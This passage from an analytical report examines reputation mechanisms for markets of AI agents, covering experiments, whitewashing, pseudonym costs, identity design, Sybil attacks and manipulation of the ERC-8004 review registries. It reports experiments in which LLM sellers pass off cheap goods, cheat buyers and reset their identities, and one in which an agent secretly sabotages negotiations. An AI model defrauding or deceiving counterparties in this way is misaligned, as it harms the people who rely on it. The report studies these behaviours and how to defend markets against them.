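In a prisoner's dilemma among 20 agents, cooperation ended at 93% with the full RepuNet system and 9% without it. Cooperation was still 90% when gossip was removed, but 46% when agents could gossip without keeping reputations. The agents therefore seem to have relied mainly on their own dealings and their freedom to drop bad partners, so this is better evidence for direct reciprocity than for trust among strangers. Some of the agents were also initially told to care about the group, so they needed less persuading to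 cooperate than the purely self-interested agents in the other experiments.

### Knowing whom to trust

An agent can judge another's character correctly and still make poor decisions. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, showed this in negotiations among five parties to a building project. A deal had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, and needed four of the five votes. Each party had its own private valuation of the options and a minimum it would accept. One of them secretly wanted the talks to fail but had to sound like an ordinary negotiator.

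The same five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row. After each one, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and it carried only these scores into the next negotiation. Some agents chose their own scoring criteria, and others followed a rubric. A third group counted good and bad observations, and the beta formula converted those counts into a score.

By the fifth project, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments. Those using the beta formula identified it mainly by raising the scores of the honest parties to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed near the starting value of 0.5 because agents reported much less negative evidence about it than positive evidence about the others, another sign that language models are slow to report bad behavior.

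Knowing who the saboteur was did little to help the parties reach a deal. The table gives the percentage of projects that ended in a deal, with ranges across the three scoring methods. Hard bargainers are honest parties instructed to hold out for more than their minimum.

| What agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, one |
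|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 47–53 | 43–48.5 | 41–46.5 | 35.5–45 |
| Scores and advice on using them | 45–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 58–68.5 |
| Random scores and the same advice | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant improvement, even though every project had a deal that met all four honest parties' minimums and that they could have passed without the saboteur.

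The agents' reasoning suggests why they didn't. Some trusted the party making an offer but turned it down because they hoped for a better one later. Others assumed that a deal would fail because the saboteur would vote against it. They then voted against it too, and this second rejection caused it to fail.

Advice on how to use the scores helped Grok considerably. To find out whether the advice improved the scores or the decisions based on them, Sarker and colleagues took the scores that Grok had formed without advice and gave them to agents that had the advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the scores formed without advice were already informative enough to support better decisions. When Gemini could choose its own criteria, it identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok did, but advice did little to improve its results.

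DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini already reached a deal about 95% of the time without trust scores, so Sarker and colleagues concentrated on the two models that had room to improve. But GPT-5.4 Mini's figure overstates how well it negotiated, because about 15% of its negotiations ended in a deal that some party accepted against its own interest.

### Buyers that watch the price

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market that resembles car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A seller could provide the cheap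 treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer earned 10 minus the price if the treatment worked, lost the price if it didn't, and earned 1.60 if it bought nothing.

The market ran for 16 rounds. In some versions, sellers kept the same name throughout, so a buyer could remember which sellers had failed it. In others, the names changed every round. Buyers never saw each other's experiences, so the comparison tested how each buyer used its own record, not a shared reputation.

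Sellers told to maximise their own payoff gave the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem. Buyers stayed away at first, but almost all of them were buying from the fourth round on, once prices had fallen. They considered the low price but not what the seller stood to gain by cheating.

Stable names made these buyers worse off. Together they earned 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by buying nothing. When the sellers' prompt stated no goal, the effect reversed, and buyers earned 184 with stable names and 103 without. Both differences were statistically clear. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation had no consistent effect on welfare in these markets, whereas in human experiments it helps more reliably.

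The theory predicts that stable names won't help in this market, because everyone knew it would end after round 16, so the sellers' cheating is no surprise. But buyers that understood the situation would have stopped buying when they could earn more by staying out.

The sellers' instructions had a much larger effect than their names. Sellers instructed to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller almost never cheated, though they charged so little that they lost money.

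### When do agents use a reputation?

These experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Where agents made good use of reputations, the software around the model usually guided them through part of the reasoning. The agents in Zhu's study wrote a judgement after each encounter and reflected on their goals before acting. RepuNet prompted each agent to assess its partner and then decide whether to keep it. In CoopEval and the repair market, the models received a history and had to work out for themselves how to use it. Only Sarker and colleagues varied the advice while holding the scores fixed, and changing the advice helped one of their two models.

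The mix of models probably matters too. Zhu's communities and RepuNet's each ran on a single model, and copies of one model are likely to interpret a complaint in the same way. In CoopEval, each agent met partners running on other models. Indirect reciprocity depends on agents agreeing about who deserves punishment, so cooperation should be harder to sustain in a mixed market. If so, the single-model results overstate how well reputations would work in open markets, but nobody has yet run the same gossip experiment with both single-model and mixed populations.

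A third difference is the length of the future. δ was 0.99 for Zhu's agents and 0.8 for CoopEval's. Both values are above the theoretical thresholds, but a model that reasons only roughly about the future may need a δ well above the threshold.

All these results may be out of date for the strongest agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer generations since Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and several of the other models were already small or cheap versions when the researchers tested them. In Zhu's study, reasoning models responded to incentives better than chat models, which suggests that more capable agents might use records better. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before they moved in CoopEval, and they scored only 0.33 and 0.38 with the simple record.

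For now, a principal would be unwise to give its buyer agent a list of ratings and assume that the agent will use them well. In the dataset example, the principal could instead write the rule into the software, so that the agent cannot order from a supplier whose score is below 0.71. The agent would then always act on the record, although the rule would be only as reliable as the score.

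## What happens when an agent can change its name, its model or its owner?

A buyer agent that refuses every supplier scoring below 0.71 also refuses every newcomer, because a new name starts at 0.50. If its principal makes an exception to give new suppliers a chance, a supplier with a bad record can use it too by taking a new name. Researchers call this whitewashing.

If new names are free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, the supplier can send junk every week, change its name before the next delivery and earn 5 a week instead of 2. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 50 to the supplier, compared with 20 for always staying honest.

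### What a new name has to cost

Let C be what the supplier loses by starting again, through a fee or worse terms. If it cheats once, it gains 3 this week and loses C next week, so cheating brings no net gain when 3 ≤ δ × C. At δ = 0.9, C must be at least 3.33. Feldman and Chuang derive the same condition in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* for a community of tit-for-tat players facing cheats that change their names after every round.

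A cost of 3.33 for starting again under a new name deters only a supplier that could do honest work instead. A supplier that can produce only junk sells it for 5, so it would still make 1.67 under each new name. Starting again must cost at least 5 to keep that supplier out.

Buyers can impose this cost themselves by giving newcomers worse terms at first, called newcomer dues. If they pay a new supplier only 1.67 for its first dataset, an honest newcomer loses 1.33 that week and then earns the usual 2 a week. If they pay nothing for the first dataset, an honest newcomer loses 3 but can still expect to earn 15 overall, while a supplier of junk gets nothing.

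If a newcomer pays its dues by offering a discount, nothing is wasted, because the buyer gains what the newcomer gives up. Dues do more harm when agents can't adjust the price. In the dataset swap, for example, an agent can treat a newcomer worse only by sending it useless data.

### Why newcomers have to pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can change names for free. In their model, a large population pairs up at random in each round for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so at α = 0.1 a player stays for ten rounds on average. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody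 can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has taken a new name between rounds.

When names are permanent, a simple rule sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they defect against anyone who broke it. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player who broke it can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

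The community could instead play grim trigger as a group, so that everyone would defect forever after anyone defected once. An agent could not then escape punishment by changing its name, but one wrong key or lost connection would end cooperation permanently.

Gentler schemes have the same problem. The community could return to cooperation after a few rounds of punishment, or mistreat newcomers only when somebody defected in the previous round. Either might work in a small group. But if 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a defection, so the punishment almost never stops.

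Friedman and Resnick's solution is to treat all newcomers worse than established players. Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Established players cooperate with each other but sometimes defect against newcomers. A player that breaks the rules, even by accident, does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

To see how often established players must collect dues, consider a player that gains 1 by cheating when α is 0.1. It has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, when it returns as a newcomer. If dues apply in that round, it loses 2 by meeting an established player (90% of the time), because it gets −1 instead of 1. It loses 1 by meeting another newcomer (10% of the time), because it can't collect dues itself. The expected loss is

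0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71.

This is more than the player gained, so collecting dues in 58% of rounds is enough. Everyone can use a public random signal to identify those rounds.

An established player gains 1 by exploiting a newcomer, and the newcomer loses 2, so the pair is worse off by 1. The average payoff per player and round is therefore

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 for full cooperation. At α = 0.1 this is about 0.947. It falls to 0.889 at α = 0.2, so cheap names do more damage in a market with many newcomers.

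Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better if the population is large, mistakes are rare and α is below 0.3. In a large population, other players' mistakes already cause so many defections that one more hardly affects how the community treats the next newcomers. A player that cheats can therefore expect to be treated afterwards like any other newcomer. This deters cheating only if established players are better off than newcomers by a certain minimum.

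The most efficient way to create this gap is for established players to exploit newcomers, because the established players gain as the newcomers lose. Newcomers could instead start with small deals and work up to larger ones, but this is more wasteful because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

Feldman and Chuang reach a similar conclusion by letting strategies compete in a donation game. Whitewashers never help anyone and always appear as strangers. Discriminators help partners with a good image score, and help strangers with some fixed probability. If half of the players start with a good score, discriminators can win only if they help strangers less than half the time. With a cost of 3, a benefit of 5 and a δ of 0.9, Feldman and Chuang's formula gives a limit of one time in five, even if everyone knows all the discriminators' records. Once the whitewashers have gone, this caution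 hurts the discriminators, because their long-run average payoff is proportional to how often they help strangers.

Although a longer future usually favours cooperation, here it favours whitewashers, because in the long run discriminators receive no more help than whitewashers do but still give up some of their own payoff to help others.

### Entry fees and single names

A community can also charge for names openly. If it shares the fees among its members, no money is wasted and nobody has to mistreat newcomers. But Friedman and Resnick point out that the payments would give members a reason to stay after losing interest, and that members who left early wouldn't recover their fee. If the operator keeps the fees instead, some people won't join.

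Fees also work badly when members differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players value money a hundred times less than poor ones. At α = 0.1, a fee of about 111 would be needed to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 during its entire stay. Markets for AI agents would have a similar problem with deals of different sizes. A fee of 3.33 stops a supplier from cheating to gain an extra 3, but not an extra 300, and a fee large enough to stop it from cheating for 300 would exclude anyone who sells datasets for 5. A bond would burden honest agents less because they get it back, but someone has to judge who was honest.

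Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person have only one trusted name per market. People can still use other names, but others will distrust them. An issuer can enforce the limit without learning which name belongs to whom:

1. The applicant creates a pseudonym in the form of a cryptographic key and masks it with a random number.
2. It sends the masked key to the issuer and signs the request with its real identity.
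3. The issuer checks that this person has no certificate for the market yet, and signs the masked key without being able to read it.
4. The applicant removes the mask. The issuer's signature remains valid, so the applicant can now prove that its pseudonym is the only one it has.

In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, and honest members lose almost nothing. It requires a reliable way to establish who people are, and a cheat may still persuade others to lend it their identities. The issuer also needs a monopoly in each market, unless competing issuers share their lists of applicants.

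For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because an operator can start as many agents as it likes. A company could still get around it by setting up subsidiaries, unless the issuer checked who owned them.

### Do people and models escape their records?

Experiments can test whether people and models take advantage of such opportunities. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei studied 236 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four. Each round paired them with a random member of their group, and there was a 95% chance of another round. In some versions, players could hide their identity before a round, which also kept their move in that round out of their record. Hiding was either free or cost 2 points. The table compares cooperation when hiding was free with cooperation when nobody could hide.

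| Who could see a player's past moves | Hid when it was free | Change in cooperation | Hid when it cost 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partners affected | 39.5% | −31.9 points | 3.3% |
| The whole group | 30.0% | −18.6 points | 2.9% |

With the fee, cooperation was not significantly different from when hiding was impossible. That is a large effect for a fee that was small compared with the 5 points a player gained by defecting against a cooperator. Kamei suggests that people find a free option especially tempting, as they do when shopping. Software may not share this tendency. Whitewashing should also be harder to stop than hiding, because players in the experiment could see that their partner was hiding and defect in response, whereas a whitewasher looks like a genuine newcomer.

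In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds. Sellers could pass off cheap goods as high quality, and buyers rated their purchases. From a certain round on, sellers could also wipe their ratings.

In each round, the researchers asked every seller whether it would reset its identity if past fraud had left it with many bad reviews. The sellers answered yes 63.4% of the time. In the market, they reset only 10.6 times per 100 decisions. The higher figure is weak evidence of what they would do, because the question was hypothetical and described even honest sellers as frauds.

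The lower figure is also hard to interpret, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating, so a clean record gave sellers no advantage. Resetting even seems to have made sellers miss a round of sales, since their instructions allowed only one action per round. But they had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so they may have thought resetting was worth the lost sales. The experiment shows that GPT-4o, by now an old model, will sometimes use a reset button, but not whether models whitewash more when doing so is profitable.

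### When a good name is worth burning

An agent that cheats and then changes its name gives up the business that the old name attracted. Gatta and colleagues show that the agents with the best reputations aren't always the safest, even though they have the most business to lose. In their model, a better reputation lets an agent handle more of its customers' money. The agent can earn a fee on this money, or take a large part of it and start again.

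In the numerical baseline, the fee is 6% and an agent that cheats can take 70%. If an agent with the best possible reputation handles 100 per round, starting again costs 5 and an agent with a new name attracts 1 per round. The table shows what each choice is worth at δ = 0.9, in the simplified case where reputations barely change while an agent is honest.

| Money handled per round | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
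|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 23.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 65.5 |

The agent that handles 40 stays honest, but the more reputable ones cheat because an agent can take 70% of the money at once, while its present and future fees are worth only 60% of it (6% divided by 1 − δ, with δ = 0.9). The loss from starting again deters small agents but not large ones. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 120% of the money, and a better reputation makes an agent less inclined to cheat.

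Gatta and colleagues also find that an agent has less reason to cheat if it must start from nothing afterwards than if it can keep its damaged name. Under the beta formula, a supplier with 98 good deliveries still scores 0.98 after one delivery of junk. If buyers count a serious fraud as just one bad report, the supplier can keep trading under its old name. A market should therefore ensure that fraud ruins the old name and that a new one starts with little business.

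The model is purely theoretical, and its customers are rather naive. They send more money to agents with better reputations without considering whether cheating has become profitable for those agents. Customers who worked this out could stop at 40.

### What should a record follow?

An operator can also keep an agent's name and change what lies behind it. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes between a model, an agent configured with particular instructions and tools, a running copy of that agent, and the authority it has received from a principal. A record could follow any of them:

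| Record attached to | What it helps to predict | What makes it out of date | Who loses from a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Abilities and habits shared by all its users | A new version | Everyone who uses the model |
| Configured agent | The quality of the next delivery | A new model, new instructions or new tools | Its principal, unless new names are cheap |
| Running copy | Very little, if it exists for only one task | The end of the task | Nobody, once the copy has stopped |
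| Principal | How much care it takes over its agents | New management or a sale | The principal, through all its agents |

Buyers can learn from a model's track record that the model garbles Japanese addresses, but that record is a poor way to discipline suppliers. If a thousand firms use the same model and one instructs its agent to cheat, the reputations of the other 999 also suffer.

The configured agent is a better guide to the next delivery, but only until it changes. *Governable Individuals* (2026) considers agents that keep learning, for example by building up a library of skills as they work. Such an agent can become a different system from the one first registered under its name, even if the operator never replaces anything.

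One response is to recertify agents whenever they change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers announce material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, and that operators then renew their agents' credentials. This keeps information about an agent's current state up to date, but as *Governable Individuals* argues, such information doesn't establish that it is still the same agent.

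If buyers discarded the old record after every update, an honest supplier would be treated as a newcomer each time it fixed a security flaw. It might then delay the fix or keep quiet about it. Buyers could instead carry over part of the record. Suppose the supplier with 98 good deliveries announces a new model, and buyers cut the weight of its past reports to a tenth. Its score falls from 0.99 to 0.92, so it stays in business. If the new model makes only bad deliveries, the score drops below 0.71 after four of them instead of 39.

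How much of an agent's record to keep should depend on how much its behaviour has changed. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark that could help measure this. It holds an agent's declared identity fixed, changes the underlying model and tests whether the agent still behaves as declared. It does not test who runs the agent, so agents run by two unrelated operators could both pass.

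*AI Identity* notes that thousands of copies of one configured agent may run at the same time. If a thousand copies each clean one dataset a week, buyers that share their reports can gather as many in a week as a single copy would generate in about 19 years. A new agent could therefore quickly earn a solid record for routine work.

But copies also share weaknesses, so their failures may coincide. Suppose 2% of deliveries are bad. If the failures are unrelated, about 20 of the thousand buyers receive a bad file each week. If they all come from one flaw that a rare file format triggers, every buyer might receive a bad file in the same one week out of 50 and none in the other 49. The average failure rate is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous for a buyer that uses several copies as backups for one another. Switching suppliers may not help either if they all use the same model.

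No single record meets all these needs. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, service address, model or software version, authority to make payments, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A buyer could then give less weight to old deliveries when the model changes, while still holding the operator responsible for them.

### Names for sale

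An agent's name can also change owners. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, every identity in the ERC-8004 registries is a token that its owner can transfer. The transfer clears the payment address linked to the agent, but the identity continues.

Letting agents sell their names can encourage honesty, although it looks like an invitation to fraud. Friedman and Resnick describe a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which traders stay honest until they leave because they can then sell their names privately. For example, a newcomer that would otherwise pay 3.33 in dues should be willing to pay up to that amount for an established name. The supplier that will shut down after Friday's delivery can gain only 3 by sending junk, so it does better to send clean data and sell its name the next day, as long as a complaint about junk would arrive in time to spoil the sale.

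However, the new owner may be less honest or less capable. In another of Tadelis's models, which treats reputation as a sign of skill, good traders may sell their names to worse ones. A good name then becomes less informative, though not worthless. In the dataset example, an operator that can produce only bad datasets could buy the name for 3.33, sell one dataset for 5 and keep 1.67. It would gain more if the name attracted larger orders.

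If buyers protected themselves by ignoring a record once its name had a new owner, nobody would pay for the name, and the departing supplier would again have no reason to send clean data on Friday.

### Should every agent have a known principal?

The company behind the supplier agent stays the same when it changes the agent's model, restarts the software or gives the agent a new name. The company also has assets to lose, and a court can hold it responsible. This makes the company, as the agent's principal, a natural place to attach the part of a reputation record that is meant to deter bad behavior.

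*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a system of this kind, called "traceable identity". Others should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Each agent would have a verifiable identifier, with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. This would help counterparties check whom they are dealing with, and help investigators find the source of any harm and intervene.

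Gatta and colleagues distinguish between protocol identity, which is a persistent entry in a registry, and economic identity, which connects that entry to a person or firm that can suffer the consequences of fraud. ERC-8004 by itself provides only protocol identity.

Knowing an agent's principal does not guarantee that the agent can be trusted. Someone can set up a new company for each fraud, and buyers may learn little about any one agent from a large company's overall record. Buyers would need to see both the agent's record and the principal's, and to trust a newly formed company no more than any other newcomer.

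There are also good reasons for anonymity. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and members of support groups for people with AIDS. Many people don't want strangers to know what they buy. If a personal assistant used the same public identity to order medicine, books and legal advice, sellers could combine their records into a detailed profile of its user.

One trusted pseudonym per market would limit this problem, but someone has to decide how broad a market is. Friedman and Resnick ask whether one market should cover eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (collectable soft toys), all of eBay or every auction site. A broader market gives buyers more evidence and makes a bad record harder to escape. It also connects activities that people may want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

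Pseudonyms that even the issuer can't trace would also protect frauds. A victim could ruin a cheat's only trusted name in that market, but couldn't find out whom to sue. If the issuer kept a list of who owned each name, it could identify the cheat to a court, but every honest user would have to trust the issuer to keep the list secret.

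## What happens when an agent can invent its own reviewers?

The operator of a supplier with a bad record can keep the supplier's name and create more agents to pose as customers and post good reports. Suppose the supplier has sent junk 100 times and every victim complained. Under the beta formula, 252 invented good reports lift its score back above 0.71, where a buyer expects to break even, while a newcomer needs only two. The operator can also damage a rival by posting false complaints.

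In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that pass for independent ones. Unlike a whitewasher, who uses new names one after another, a Sybil attacker uses many at once.

### Why an open market can't rule it out

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large open network cannot prevent one party from posing as many unless some authority vouches for identities. A computer that knows others only through their messages has just three ways to learn whether two identities belong to different parties. It can ask an authority, test the identities itself or rely on what other members tell it.

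To test for itself whether its agents are separate parties, a market has to set a task that one party could not do alone for all of them. It could, for example, make each new agent solve a puzzle that keeps a cheap server busy for an hour. But an operator with 1,000 such servers can solve 1,000 puzzles in that hour. And if agents can join at different times, a single server can collect any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another. To prevent this, the market would have to test all its members at the same moment.

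Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much. Suppose the market accepts any identity that three members vouch for. An attacker that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, an attacker with one cheap server can present a different identity to each group of three, and so get 100 identities accepted in a market with 300 honest members.

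Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and more parties must vouch for an identity than there are attackers. No large market could meet these conditions.

Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever hands out the addresses. An authority must still make sure that nobody gets two identities, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this.

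A market can still make false identities harder to create. Traupman mentions two common methods, which are to make new users use some computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. CAPTCHAs are useless here because the honest members are software too.

### Scores that treat everyone alike

Even a well-designed score can fail if it has no fixed starting point. Traupman reports that Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that a reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks if its scores would stay the same after all the agents swapped labels.

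Imagine a market of 50 agents in which agent S has the best score. The operator of a bad supplier creates 50 false agents and has them file the same reports about one another that the real agents filed. The records now contain two identical markets. If scores depend only on the pattern of reports, the false agent that copies S must get the same score as S, and a buyer can't tell them apart.

The beta formula is one such score. EigenTrust avoids the problem by starting from agents that its operator chose to trust. A buyer can also start from itself and trust others only as far as its own contacts connect it to them.

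### How flow limits what false agents gain

In a flow-based system, each agent sets a limit on how much it will risk on each agent it knows. In this example, S is an honest supplier, and X belongs to an operator that has also created 1,000 false agents.

| Who trusts whom | Limit |
|---|---|
| The buyer trusts Q | 30 |
| The buyer trusts R | 20 |
| Q trusts S | 25 |
| R trusts S | 15 |
| Q trusts X | 10 |
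| X and the false agents trust one another | 1,000 each |

The buyer has never dealt with S but can risk up to 40 on it, 25 through Q and 15 through R. It can risk only 10 on X, because every path to X passes through Q's limit of 10. Every path to the false agents passes through the same link, so the buyer can risk no more than 10 on X and the false agents combined. The operator gains nothing by creating another million agents or raising the limits among them.

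If X serves R well and R sets a limit of 10 for X, the total rises to 20. The operator can therefore increase the amount it could steal only by winning the trust of honest agents.

The limit protects the buyer's money, but it doesn't show whether X is honest. An honest newcomer that nobody knows has a limit of zero. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe an inherent trade-off in decentralised reputation systems between being general, working without trusted parties and resisting Sybil attacks.

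### A public registry open to anyone

The ERC-8004 registries are a real-world test of a system that records feedback without checking who gives it. They went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later.

An agent's token in the identity registry can point to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Each piece of feedback in the reputation registry is a number with up to two free-form labels for what it measures. The standard also describes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else rerun the job.

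Anyone can register an agent for the price of a transaction. Anyone can also review it, except the wallets that own or operate it, and an owner can get around that rule with a new wallet. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each customer before the customer could review it. This would have kept strangers from posting false complaints, but an owner could still have authorised fake customers of its own. The live contracts don't require authorisation.

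*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* analyses every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
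| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents don't seem to offer anything. The 3–15% in the second row list a service, but it may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of entries point to no file. One stock description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covers 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. An empty entry isn't necessarily a fraud, though. An owner may reserve a name before the agent is ready, and a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to others.

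The reviews are also hard to compare. The number in a review can be a rating, a yes or no, a response time or an amount of revenue. On Base, 730 reviews contained revenue figures above 100. On Ethereum, reviewers who used the label "review" mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

Few reviews showed any sign that the reviewer had been a customer, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service. A commenter on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum post about the feedback on Ethereum, also warned that agents may deal with each other without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

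The registries have kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. The count doesn't separate working agents from placeholders, and it may cover more blockchains than the three in the table.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet normally needs a little cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that wallet, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

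This method can flag innocent people. Many customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first funds from the same exchange wallet. The published method excludes smart contracts as funders, but its description lists no exclusion for exchanges. A platform that gives its users a small starting balance would also make them look coordinated.

The method can miss real attackers too. An operator could avoid detection by funding each wallet through a separate withdrawal from an exchange that uses many wallets. The method also ignores smart contracts, so it can miss operators that distribute money through one. The researchers traced transactions on Base by hand and found an operator that had funded 80 wallets this way. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

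Other patterns support the general finding, at least for BSC and Base. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Their reviews covered just 312 agents. These reviewers are clearly not independent customers, even if the exact percentages in the table are unreliable. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum, where unflagged reviewers wrote most of the reviews.

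But coordinated reviewers aren't always trying to inflate scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews on Ethereum, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points. The increase was 15.9 points for those with a valid file and a service, which buyers are most likely to choose. On BSC, flagged reviews lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some of these reviewers may be automated monitoring services, or people generating activity in the hope of a reward. The study doesn't establish whether any buyer lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

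### How one review can move an average

The live contracts accept any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and their summary function returns a plain average. To move an agent with n reviews to a target score, an attacker needs a single review with the value

(n + 1) × target − n × current average.

If an agent has ten reviews averaging 50, one review of 545 raises its average to 95. Honest reviews offer little protection against such manipulation. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

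A cap of 100 would stop this, but an agent could still use many false reviews. The agent with ten reviews averaging 50 would need 40 perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents would need fewer because they have far fewer reviews or start closer to 90. On each blockchain, the median agent with ratings out of 100 needs only one perfect review to reach 90, and 68–88% of agents need at most five.

The median transaction fee for a review was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base fee, the supplier with 100 complaints could post its 252 false reports for 68 cents. The researchers could identify payments to some agents on Base, and the median amount received was $0.70, 259 times the fee for a review. This is a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, because it omits payments the researchers couldn't match to an agent and includes some money that an honest agent would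 have earned anyway.

### The designers' reply

A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges this weakness, warning that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents. It describes the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. The designers expect other services to decide which reviewers to trust and to calculate better scores, so the live summary function requires callers to name the reviewers to include. The designers also want security to increase with the value at risk. Reviews might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would call for validation.

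Two good reasons to keep the standard simple are that different markets need different scores and that a public record lets outsiders detect manipulation, as this study did. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant similarly argued against building in a bond, saying that no single design would suit all the ways people use agents.

But in May 2026 the other parts weren't ready. The researchers found no established system for rating reviewers and no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains, so an agent with a lot at stake had no registry of independent checks to use. A buyer told to include only trustworthy reviewers also has its original problem again, because it must work out which reviewers to trust.

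### Medians and proof of payment

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends using a median or trimmed average, so that one extreme review can't decide the score. An attacker needs more false reviews than honest ones to control a median. For the agent with 1,552 reviews, that would cost about $4.19 at the Base price. The average reviewed agent on Base has 4.3 reviews, so five false ones, costing a little over a cent, would usually be enough. The paper also recommends limiting each reviewer's influence. This would reduce the effect of the wallet on Base that reviewed the same agent 1,181 times, but an operator could spread the same reviews over 1,181 wallets.

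A more promising recommendation is to require proof that the reviewer paid the agent. Reviewers can already attach this proof, but the contracts don't check it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the 770 reviews with a declared proof of payment, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. The registry would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the reviewed agent before posting the review.

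Checking whether a payment cited in a review was for the agent being reviewed can be technically difficult. Of 669 reviews on Base that identified a specific payment, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow contract, which holds money for many agents until they finish their jobs. These payments don't show which agent they were for.

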